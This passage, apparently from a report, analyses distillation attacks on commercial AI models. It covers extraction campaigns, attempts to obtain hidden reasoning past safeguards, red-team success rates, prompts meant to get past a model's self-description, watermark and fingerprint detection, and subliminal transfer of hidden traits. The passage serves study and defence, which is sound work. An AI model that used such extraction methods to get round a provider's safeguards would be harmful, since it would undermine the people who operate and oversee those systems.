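Stronger guarantees exist for a different problem, preventing the extraction of text that a model may have memorised from its training data, such as clinical notes or copyrighted books. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) proposes a direct measure of how hard such text is to extract, because guarantees that an attacker cannot tell two training sets apart can be misleading about this. For a minimum length $l$ and a security level $b$, an interface is $(l,b)$-inextractable for a protected collection if an attacker needs at least $2^b$ independent attempts, on average, to extract any passage of $l$ or more words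 or tokens from the collection.

If a single attempt produces passage $z$ with probability $P(z)$, the average number of attempts is $1/P(z)$, so the condition amounts to

$$\max_{z}\,P(z)\le 2^{-b}$$

over all protected passages of the required length. With $l=50$ and $b=20$, the easiest 50-word passage to extract must take about a million attempts. If one paragraph comes out once in a thousand attempts, $b$ can't reach 10, however well the model protects everything else. There is also a ceiling on $b$, since an attacker might guess a passage without using the model at all.

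The definition covers the recovery of training data, and no similar bound follows for copying what a model can do. An attacker who fails to extract a memorised passage is no closer to it on the next attempt, because the definition treats attempts as independent. An attacker who copies behaviour can combine information from all the answers. For example, logistic regression with ten input features has eleven unknown numbers. If each number takes 16 bits, there are $2^{176}$ possible models, far too many to find the right one by guessing, but Tramèr and colleagues' equation-solving method finds it with eleven queries.

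Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks that resist exact recovery, but a clone of a commercial model only has to approximate it on the inputs that matter to the attacker. A bound would also have to hold for every public model the attacker might start from, including better ones released after the proof.

The largest difference is that a provider can filter out a protected passage without making the rest of the service less useful, but can't withhold the model's general behaviour in the same way. This is because each correct, readable answer it sells is also an example that an attacker can train on.

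## Extraction figures published by Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published extraction figures from internal tests and from their records of accounts, requests and replies. When strangers try to copy a company's model, the company has only such records, whereas researchers in most of the experiments described so far chose the attacker, counted the queries and tested the clone.

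The main figures are in four posts. Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) in February, and OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* in September. Anthropic then published *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) on 12 October, and OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November.

The posts give figures for different stages of copying. A request meant to obtain training material is an attempt, whether or not the attacker gets any data from it. The attacker gains capability only if training on that data makes a model better than it would have been without it. A company can count the attempts it recognises and estimate how much data it lost, but to measure the gain in capability it would need the attacker's model and a comparable model trained without that data.

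| Post | What the company counted | Out of what | Period | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | over 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 accounts | not given | not given | replies obtained |
| OpenAI, September | 16,000 requests, over 4,000 users | not given | 24 and 25 July | attempts |
| Anthropic, October | reasoning tokens extracted, down 90 to 99% | earlier amount, not reported | not reported | data obtained |
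| Anthropic, October | false positives, under 0.1% | unit not reported | not reported | harm to honest customers |
| OpenAI, November | successful attacks, down from 54.0% to 0.2% and from 22.9% to 0.9% | test attempts, number not reported | internal test | success per attempt |

*All figures are the companies' own. "Not reported" refers to the news coverage, which mentions no outside check of any of them.*

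### Sixteen million exchanges

Anthropic attributed the February exchanges to three Chinese developers. DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, for over 3.4 million, and MiniMax for over 13 million, or almost four fifths of the total. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, and it describes all the accounts as fraudulent.

To identify the companies, Anthropic compared internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. In some cases, other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic also matched metadata from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's traffic against the company's public product plans. Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the records, so outsiders can't repeat the attribution.

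The post gives no dates for the traffic. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would average about 113,000 a day over a month, or about 9,300 a day over a year. The post also omits Claude's total traffic, so readers can't tell what share of it came from the three companies.

The number of accounts does not reliably indicate how much was copied. Accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each overall. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, and if that means fewer than 1,000, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. The resale services that supply such accounts replace any that Anthropic bans, so a higher count may partly reflect faster bans.

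Exchanges also vary in how much information they contain. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to grade answers, which may yield only a single number to use as a reward in reinforcement learning. Others asked for worked reasoning or for politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions. MiniMax mostly sought programming and tool use, where a single task can take dozens of exchanges. At 50 exchanges per task, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cover 260,000 tasks.

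One resale network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests from ordinary customers. Anthropic does not explain in its post how it decided which requests to count. If it counted everything that such accounts sent, the total is too high, but if it counted only requests that fit a suspicious pattern, it missed any distillation requests that looked ordinary.

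### Requests that may have failed

The campaign described in OpenAI's September post was an attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. It began at low volume on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI recorded 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, further investigation found related prompts across a cluster of over 15,000 users, which OpenAI had fully disrupted by 28 July.

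Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, wrote instead that the number of suspicious users "had climbed" to 15,000 by 28 July. That would mean the campaign nearly quadrupled in three days, whereas The Tribune attributed the higher number to a wider search by OpenAI. Punto Informatico's *Distillazione non autorizzata* supports The Tribune on this point.

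OpenAI counted attempts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that these were "not necessarily successful" and that OpenAI did not give a success rate, name the target models or say how many of the users had links to Moonshot. The two-day peak would have produced 16,000 reasoning traces if every request had worked, or 160 if one in a hundred had.

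OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, and said it didn't know whether a single actor was behind all of it. Its post offered no technical evidence for the attribution, and the company told Johnson it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Publishing the evidence might well help attackers avoid detection, but without it readers can't check the attribution.

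The users in the July peak sent about four suspicious requests each over two days. Anthropic reported a similar pattern in September, saying that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 requests from its own customers through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. Each account averaged between five and six requests a day, fewer than a busy programmer might send, so a company has to link the accounts to detect the campaign.

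Those 300,000 requests also differ from prompts an attacker writes to teach a model a particular skill. A developer might relay a customer's question to Claude and pass off the answer as its own model's, keep the answer for training, or do both. The total doesn't show how many requests served each purpose.

Independent researchers reported related weaknesses in services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI confirmed that the weaknesses were real. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks after the companies acknowledged their report. These findings support the claim that hidden reasoning had been exposed, but they do not confirm the number of requests or who sent them.

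### What a 90 to 99% cut leaves

In October, Anthropic moved from counting traffic to estimating how much data attackers obtained. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, reports that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" was 10 to 100 times lower than before. This measure therefore excludes final answers, finished code and tool calls. An attacker who switched from reasoning traces to finished code would lower Anthropic's count while still collecting useful data.

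Anthropic calls the result "early evidence". The news reports do not give the earlier token count, the dates compared or the estimation method.

The two ends of this range would have very different effects. If attackers had been getting 100 billion reasoning tokens a month, a 90% cut would leave them 10 billion and a 99% cut 1 billion. By the earlier estimate, the reasoning examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1 contained about 5.3 billion tokens. Attackers could still collect that many in about two weeks after a 90% cut, but would need more than five months after a 99% cut.

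A loss of data doesn't translate directly into a loss of ability. As an illustration, suppose each tenfold increase in data adds five points to a clone's test score. With $N$ the original amount of data and $N'$ the amount left, the loss is

$$5\log_{10}\frac{N}{N'}$$

A 90% cut in the data would then lower the clone's score by five points, and a 99% cut would lower it by ten. A clone that would have scored 80 with all the data would still score 70 with 1% of it.

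How much a cut in data damages a clone depends on the attacker. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiment on photographs, each tenfold increase in queries between 250 and 4,000 raised accuracy by about 4.4 points for an attacker who also used unlabelled images and by about 27 points for one who did not. The same percentage cut in data would therefore do far more damage to the second attacker's clone.

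The s1 experiments are closer to Anthropic's case. When the researchers cut the reasoning traces by 98%, the clone solved only one fewer of 30 competition problems if they chose carefully which traces to keep, but five fewer if they chose at random. An attacker left with fewer attempts can likewise use them on the most useful questions, although a defence may block exactly those.

### Honest customers caught by the filter

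Anthropic reports a false positive rate of less than 0.1% for the system that blocks extraction, which the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes as a two-stage classifier. This rate is the share of honest use that the system wrongly treats as an attack. It does not measure how many attacks get through, since a filter that never blocked anything would have a false positive rate of zero.

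The coverage also doesn't specify whether the 0.1% refers to requests, conversations or customers. If it refers to requests and errors are independent, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests has up to a 63% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. If it refers to customers, at most one honest customer in a thousand is affected.

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests is an attack, and that a filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest requests. Out of 10 million requests, it would flag 990 attacks and about 10,000 honest requests, so about 91% of the flags would be wrong. Banning accounts after a single flag would usually mean banning honest customers. Combining flags with signs of coordination, such as shared payment methods, makes bans more reliable.

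The errors are also probably more common for some customers than others. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), people also use each of the common distillation methods for harmless purposes. Teachers ask for worked solutions, and researchers have models grade other models' answers. Even if the average error rate is 0.1%, the rate could therefore be much higher among customers whose work resembles extraction.

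Anthropic says the measures cost it significant revenue and that it turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks. That total doesn't measure how much training data Anthropic kept from attackers, because the networks also carry ordinary customers' requests.

### Success per attempt

OpenAI's November figures come from automated red-teaming of its own models, in which other AI models tried to obtain the protected reasoning and adapted their approach. Asianet Newsable reports that attempts to obtain reasoning from an earlier request succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

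The first result is a 270-fold reduction and the second is about 25-fold. But an attacker who wants any reasoning trace can choose the easier target, which was reasoning from earlier requests before the update (54.0% success) and reasoning from the current request afterwards (0.9%). That attacker's success rate fell about 60-fold.

The attackers could see only what a customer sees. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, the figures pool the results of six attacker models, and a pooled average can hide one effective model. If the six made equal numbers of attempts and only one ever succeeded, its success rate would be 1.2% for earlier requests and 5.4% for the current one. A real attacker would use only that model.

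As an illustration of persistence, suppose that 0.2% were the chance of success on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.002)^{1000}\approx 0.86$$

or about 86%. The average number of successes would be two, compared with 540 at the old rate. One trace is enough to prove that a weakness exists, but a clone needs many. At 0.2%, an attacker would need about 500,000 attempts on average to collect 1,000 traces, the size of s1's final training set. At 54%, fewer than 1,900 would do.

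Attempts are unlikely to be independent, though. Repeating a kind of request that the safeguards reliably block achieves nothing, but if an attacker finds wording that works, the next attempts may succeed much more often than one in 500. OpenAI can respond by banning accounts and fixing the weakness, so the outcome also depends on how quickly each side acts, which an average success rate doesn't measure.

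The accounts don't report the number of attempts, how much of a trace counted as a success, or whether an attempt was one request or a whole conversation. OpenAI changed the model and its safeguards together, which included training the model to refuse, classifiers for inputs and outputs, and limits on the API. The combined result can't show which changes helped, so another company could not assume that copying one of them would give similar protection.

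OpenAI reports that it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week for unauthorised distillation, and that the pace rose sharply over the summer. The increase could come from more attacks, better detection, or attackers spreading the same work over more accounts.

### Extraction outside the records

The amount of extraction a company records depends on how much occurs and what share the company detects. Suppose attackers obtain 100 million tokens in one month and the company detects 80 million of them. After a new defence, attackers obtain 50 million but hide so well that the company detects only 8 million. Recorded extraction would fall by 90%, but actual extraction would fall by only 50%. Anthropic may have corrected for this, but readers can't tell without knowing its method.

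The risk is greatest just after a defence changes, because attackers then have a reason to change too. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a February letter from OpenAI to a US congressional committee. In it, OpenAI described Chinese firms as using networks of unauthorised resellers, and described a shift from collecting reasoning to pipelines that combine synthetic data, data cleaning and reinforcement-style training on preferences. A detector built to recognise requests for reasoning could miss much of that work.

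Attackers can also move to another provider. If a campaign moves from Claude to Gemini, Anthropic's count falls, but the attacker may collect as much data as before. Google reported in February that one campaign had sent more than 100,000 prompts to copy the reasoning of its Gemini models in languages other than English. The same model may also be available through several cloud companies, and in September OpenAI still had to ensure that partner-hosted versions had the same protections as its own products.

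Buying conversation logs leaves even less evidence. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have purchased records of conversations from third-party services that use Western models. The original requests came from real users with legitimate accounts, so the provider had no reason to flag them. A developer can buy the logs months later without ever querying the model. The buyer cannot choose the questions, but the imitations of ChatGPT showed that conversations collected by other people can be enough to train a clone.

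### What the exchanges could contribute to a model

In its February post, Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of the three Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but it gives no measurement of that part. OpenAI measured a difference in ability between student models trained with and without exact reasoning traces, but it trained those models itself.

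Outsiders can roughly estimate what such volumes could achieve from published distillation experiments. The clone of R1 that outscored DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run was trained on about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are less than a fifth of that, Moonshot's 3.4 million are about four times as many, and MiniMax's 13 million are about 16 times as many.

If Claude's replies averaged only 331 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain as many tokens as R1's reasoning examples, an estimated 5.3 billion. The three developers together could therefore have collected enough text for a substantial round of fine-tuning. Even 150,000 good exchanges could matter, since s1 improved a great deal with 1,000 examples.

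That estimate of the data's effect assumes favourable conditions. DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning, while an outsider often sees only final answers or summaries. The clone was also much smaller than the models these companies now build, so the same examples might improve those models less. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a clone's abilities depend on the computing power available to train it, which a count of exchanges doesn't measure.

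Anthropic says that the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, extracted cybersecurity skills from American models to develop GLM-5.3. A US government centre assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. The assessment alone can't show how much of that capability came from Claude. Measuring that would require a comparison with a similar model developed without access to Claude. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

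### Who benefits from the figures

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, costs several times less to use than its American rivals, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Customers may be less willing to buy a cheaper model if they believe it is a stolen copy, and sanctions could keep it off the market.

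Anthropic also uses its February exchange counts to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. It reasons that extraction on this scale requires these chips, so restricting them would limit copying as well as ordinary training. The counts alone can't establish this, because they don't show how much computing the accused companies used or what they gained. A company can also use large attack figures to argue for government help, and large reductions to present its safeguards as effective.

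The companies' figures may be accurate. If Anthropic turned away significant revenue, as it claims, that suggests it was willing to pay for better protection. But the companies choose what to publish and hold the evidence needed to check it, so figures that outsiders can reproduce deserve more weight.

Computer Weekly points out that Anthropic and OpenAI face similar complaints themselves. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and OpenAI faces copyright cases over its training data. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their conduct differed from the Chinese firms' and received no answer before publication. These disputes concern fairness and law and don't affect whether the extraction counts are right.

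### The accusation about Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, White House science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios said the United States had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* also reports his claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform to switch quickly between access methods. The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said US authorities were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. In the reported remarks, Bessent did not name any models or describe a test.

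*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers who spoke to the South China Morning Post objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some experts questioned whether Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two came out so close together. The timing doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from Fable, particularly late in training, or the possibility that K3 learned from older Claude models.

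The 3.4 million exchanges in Anthropic's February count almost certainly involved models earlier than Fable, which was still a recent release in July. They may show that Moonshot had the means and the intention to copy Claude, but not that it copied Fable.

The public evidence about K3 itself came from its replies. A widely shared screenshot showed K3 calling itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis in which K3 did this in a significant share of replies. This may indicate that K3 was trained on answers extracted from Claude, but a model can also learn to call itself Claude from Claude's answers posted online. DeepSeek gave a similar explanation for traces of OpenAI's models in its training data.

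In July, Moonshot denied that K3 was the product of distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI made its own accusation two months later. Computer Weekly's article on the February accusations includes no reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax.

The Chinese government has called such claims groundless and attributed the country's progress to domestic research, investment and international cooperation. It has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses the allegations to contain Chinese AI. The White House has not published the information behind Kratsios's claim, and Moonshot denied the claim without releasing the training records that could refute it.

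## Similarity scores between released models

People suspected Kimi K3 of copying Claude because of replies that any user could see. Outsiders can't inspect a developer's training data, but they can send the same prompts to two public models and compare the answers. Several research groups have used such comparisons to try to determine whether one model learned from the other.

### Two scores for distillation

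*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposed two tests. In the first, a judge model compares a tested model's answer with a reference model's answer to the same prompt. It rates how similar they are in style, logical structure and content, then gives an overall score from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (very similar). The main reference was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The prompts came from three public sets: ArenaHard for general requests, Numina for mathematics, and ShareGPT, the collection of ChatGPT conversations.

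| Model tested | Reference | All three sets | Mathematics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o, August | 3.63 | 3.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, August | 3.74 | 4.11 |
| Phi-4 | GPT-4o, August | 4.05 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o, August | 4.10 | 4.13 |
| Qwen-Max | GPT-4o, August | 4.17 | 4.34 |
| GPT-4o, May | GPT-4o, August | 4.24 | 4.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | o1-preview | not reported | 4.68 |
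| o1, December | o1-preview | not reported | 4.50 |
| R1 clone, Llama 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | not reported | 3.78 |
| R1 clone, Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | not reported | 3.25 |

*Selected results from Lee and colleagues.*

Lee and colleagues treat a high score as a high degree of distillation, and conclude that most well-known models show one, except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. Their results for known clones undermine this reading. DeepSeek trained its R1 clones on hundreds of thousands of R1's outputs, yet the closest of them scored only 3.78. On the same mathematics questions, nine of the ten models from other companies, including Claude, scored higher than that against GPT-4o. R1 was also closer to o1-preview than OpenAI's own later o1 was. If the scores measured distillation, they would mean that DeepSeek copied R1 from o1-preview and that R1's clones were only slightly distilled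 from R1.

Lee and colleagues also checked the score by training a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on their evaluation data. Its similarity score with GPT-4o rose with each pass through the data, from 4.01 to 4.31 on mathematics. But they tested it on the same prompts it was trained on, which an investigator of a real model could rarely do. Its final score was still lower than the 4.40 of the 72-billion-weight Qwen model, which was not trained on this data in the experiment.

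The scale has no useful upper reference point either. GPT-4o scored 5 against itself, but 99.5% of the two-word sequences matched, so the judge was comparing two nearly identical texts. A second set of GPT-4o's answers, like the second replies that Gudibande and colleagues collected from ChatGPT, would show how high a perfect copy could score.

### Models that give the wrong name

The second test measures whether models misstate who made them. Lee and colleagues asked each model about its developers, location and technology, using an automatic tool to place the questions inside prompts meant to get past the model's trained self-description. Under their strict rule, an answer counts as a misstatement if the model claims to be ChatGPT or Claude, or to come from OpenAI or Anthropic. A model copied from Gemini could therefore call itself Gemini without being counted.

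GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave suspicious answers most often, and Claude and Doubao almost never did. DeepSeek-V3 scored 25% under the strict rule but 7% under an even stricter one, which counts a reply only if it brings up another identity that the prompt had not mentioned. Many of the prompts involved role-play, so some of the difference probably comes from suggestion.

Developers can also remove the evidence through further training. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 21%, while the chat version made from it scored 0%. The later training taught the model to give the right name, whatever it had learned before from other models' outputs. Phi-4 did not have the highest score, although Lee and colleagues describe it as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT. It mostly said that Microsoft had developed it, sometimes together with OpenAI. A low score therefore can't rule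 out copying, especially by a developer who has reason to hide it.

The two tests can also suggest different originals. Among models from companies other than OpenAI, Qwen-Max was the most similar to GPT-4o, but 32% of its strict identity errors involved Claude. Its developers may have used text from both models, or from neither directly.

### Other reasons for likeness

Models learn from overlapping collections of web pages, including pages that other models wrote. In one kind of confusion, a model refers users to another company's tools. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) attributes this to general training data that mentions popular services. Lee and colleagues likewise suggest that the base Qwen model learned from the web to call itself GPT. K3 may have learned to call itself Claude in the same way.

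Two models may also resemble each other because both learned from a third. The ChatGPT conversations in ShareGPT are an obvious candidate, since any developer could download them, and Lee and colleagues used ShareGPT prompts in their test. Similar training methods can have the same effect. If two companies reward answers that people prefer, both models may learn to write lists with headings and a short summary at the end.

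Released models also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, so the models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. The suggested causes are overlapping data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture.

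*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found one pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models, but there may be an undisclosed one, so the example can't prove that the agreement is a coincidence. The study also found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so a suspected clone will look more like the original simply because it is accurate.

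### Controls that would help

Comparison with other models can rule out some of these explanations. A model released before the original can't have learned from it, so if that model scores as high as the suspect, the suspect's score is not evidence of copying. The earlier model also has to predate every previous version of the original, because text from those versions may have been online. But older models are usually weaker, which may explain their lower scores.

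Comparing the suspect with unrelated models of about the same ability addresses this problem. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses such control models to estimate how much agreement occurs by coincidence, then tests whether the suspect agrees with the supposed parent significantly more than the most similar control does. The method is meant to detect models made by fine-tuning another model's weights, which usually changes behaviour less than distillation into a different model does. But the same comparison would make a distillation score easier to interpret. If the suspect scores 4.2 and equally capable controls score between 3.9 and 4.2, the suspect's score is not evidence of distillation.

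Truly unrelated controls are hard to find. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) warns that released models suspected as teachers may have been distilled from one another. It reports that distillation is quite hard to detect from a single model, but easier with an earlier version of the same model for comparison. The earlier version already reflects the developer's usual data and methods, so much of their effect cancels out, as it does with the no-access baseline. Newer web pages and a new training recipe would still contribute to the difference.

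Some methods only choose among a given set of candidate teachers, which is easier than deciding whether a model has a teacher at all. According to *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), a classifier based on sentence patterns assigns every answer to one of the candidates and has no built-in way to reject them all. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) tested a clone known to come from R1 and could "to some extent" pick R1 over gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

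Rare errors are better evidence than general likeness, provided that the evaluator first checks how rare they are. Suppose an original makes 20 odd mistakes, and unrelated models of equal ability repeat each one 2% of the time. A suspect with no connection would repeat 0.4 of them on average. If the mistakes are independent, it would repeat six or more with a probability of

$$\sum_{j=6}^{20}\binom{20}{j}(0.02)^j(0.98)^{20-j}\approx 0.000002$$

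or about two in a million. Six shared mistakes that half of all models make would mean very little. Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions are especially weak evidence, because a misleading option can attract many models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong option with high confidence, though on only 46 questions, too few to exclude chance.

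Even a convincing set of shared rare errors shows only that the two models are connected. The suspect model may have learned the errors from the original's answers, from public posts that quoted those answers, or from another clone. The errors may also have started in the suspect model, if the original's developer trained on its text.

### Whether two services run the same model

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a stricter statistical test, which checks whether two services return replies from the same distribution, meaning that each possible reply to a prompt is equally likely from both. The test is for customers who pay a hosting company for a particular open model, because the company may save money by secretly running a version with its weights rounded to fewer bits.

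The customer collects replies to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy. Let $k$ be the number of positions at which two replies have the same token. If $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the first source and $z$ and $z'$ from the second, the distance between the sources is, apart from scaling,

$$D=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

If two replies from the same source match at 12 positions on average, for both sources, and replies from different sources match at 10, then $D=12+12-2\times10=4$. If the sources were identical, $D$ would be about 0. To see whether 4 could arise by chance, the customer can pool all the replies, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate $D$. If the original value exceeds 95% of the recalculated ones, the test rejects the hypothesis that the sources are identical at the 5% level.

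The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference. With an average of ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the median power was 77.4% against versions of a model with rounded weights or watermarked output. The test distinguished entirely different models every time, except within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75% for some pairs.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models, for less than a dollar per test. Eleven of the services returned replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. One was about as far from the Llama model it claimed to run as that model was from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

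A good clone would almost certainly fail this test. It could solve the same problems as the original and explain them equally well, but if it began its replies with an extra word, every later token would move one position and the matches would disappear. The test could usually detect that Llama-3 8B had been fine-tuned with a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Rejection therefore shows that two services differ, but not that their models are independent.

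Passing the test might indicate that a developer relays customers' requests to another company's model, as Anthropic accused Moonshot of doing, since the replies would then come from the original. But a relay could fail if it adds hidden instructions that change the replies, and a different model could pass if the sample is small. *DiFR* (2025) describes a related test that checks where a service's tokens rank in a reference model's probabilities. It requires those probabilities, which the original's owner has but most outsiders don't.

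### Watermarks that survive training

An owner who prepares in advance can look for a watermark that ordinary similarity between models would not produce. In a common type, a secret key and the preceding tokens select a random part of the vocabulary, the "green list", at every step. The service makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than chance would produce.

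In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a weak preference for the tokens the watermark favors, an effect they call radioactivity. They had Llama-2-chat write 100,000 instructions with answers, then trained the older Llama-1 on sets in which 0 to 100% of the text was watermarked. The green list held a quarter of the vocabulary and depended on the previous two tokens.

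The preference is too weak to see in a single reply, so the test scores hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the suspect is unconnected to the key, the number of green tokens $S$ among $N$ scored tokens follows a binomial distribution with mean $N/4$. The p-value is the chance, under this distribution, of a count at least as high as the one observed. With 600,000 tokens, the expected count is 150,000 and the standard deviation is about 335. A clone with 25.3% green tokens would have 151,800, a count that an unconnected model would reach about once in 25 million tests.

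| What the owner knows about the training data | Access to the clone's weights | Access to its replies only |
|---|---|---|
| Has kept the outputs that the attacker collected | 1% watermarked: p below $10^{-30}$ | 1% watermarked: p below $10^{-10}$ |
| Does not know which outputs the attacker used | 5% watermarked: p below $10^{-5}$ | at least 10% watermarked needed for p below $10^{-5}$ |

*Results from Sander and colleagues.*

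These p-values are reliable only if the evaluator counts each combination of tokens once and ignores those already in the prompt. The prompts contain watermarked text, so a model that repeats a phrase from them will produce green tokens. When Sander and colleagues left out these precautions, a model that had never trained on watermarked text gave an average p-value below $10^{-30}$, a false positive. With the precautions, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such a model.

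Shared knowledge, equal ability and a similar writing style don't explain a preference for tokens that a secret key picked at random, so the watermark test is much better evidence of a connection than a similarity score. It doesn't identify who queried the original, because watermarked replies can reach a developer through public web pages or another company's clone. Officials who say they have found watermarks, as Scott Bessent did of Chinese models, would need to publish the number of tokens scored and the p-value for anyone to judge the claim.

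An attacker can weaken the trace by fine-tuning the model again on text written by people. When 10% of the training data was watermarked, this raised the average p-value from about $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, which is still strong evidence. The watermark's design also matters. A green list that depended on four previous tokens left almost no detectable trace when all the data was watermarked and only the fine-tuned model's replies could be examined. The owner also cannot add a watermark to outputs that attackers have already collected.

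### Fingerprints designed for distillation

The older watermark raises every green token's score by the same amount, whether or not a clone is likely to learn from it. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapted antidistillation sampling to find tokens that would make a clone favour the green list, instead of tokens that would make it worse at the task. They again use a proxy student, and change the score of token $v$ in proportion to

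$$\Delta(v)=q(v)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[v\text{ is green}]-G\big)$$

where $q(v)$ is the proxy's probability for the token and $G$ is its total probability for all green tokens. If $G$ is 0.5, a green token with a proxy probability of 40% gets an increase of 0.2, while one with a probability of 0.1% gets only 0.0005. The older watermark would push both equally and so produce more odd word choices.

In the hardest setting, the owner saw only the clone's replies, did not know its training data and used a different model as a proxy. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clones on fingerprinted answers to school mathematics problems and 100 on ordinary answers. At a threshold that flagged none of the ordinary clones, the new method detected 55% of the fingerprinted clones, while the older watermark detected 24%. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%, and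 the threshold was set using the same trials.

The fingerprint also reduced the original model's accuracy on school mathematics problems, which was 67% at this setting and about 80% at a weaker one. Xu and colleagues consider the loss tolerable, but few customers would accept a service that got a third of these problems wrong. The paper suggests that providers fingerprint only their responses to suspicious requests. An attacker whose requests look ordinary would then collect data without the fingerprint, and mixing this with fingerprinted data weakens the trace.

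*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. It concerns thieves who already have a model's weights and distil the model into another to hide its origin. The test flagged 79% and 81% of texts by two such clones. It also flagged 1.4% and 1.3% of texts by clones of the unmarked originals, above the target false-positive rate of 1%. This small excess shows that a threshold set on ordinary text may give too many false positives on text from distilled models, so an evaluator should include unmarked clones among the controls.

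### Traits passed through unrelated text

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a clone can acquire a preference from data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. In their experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. A student model trained on the rest, without seeing that instruction, sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

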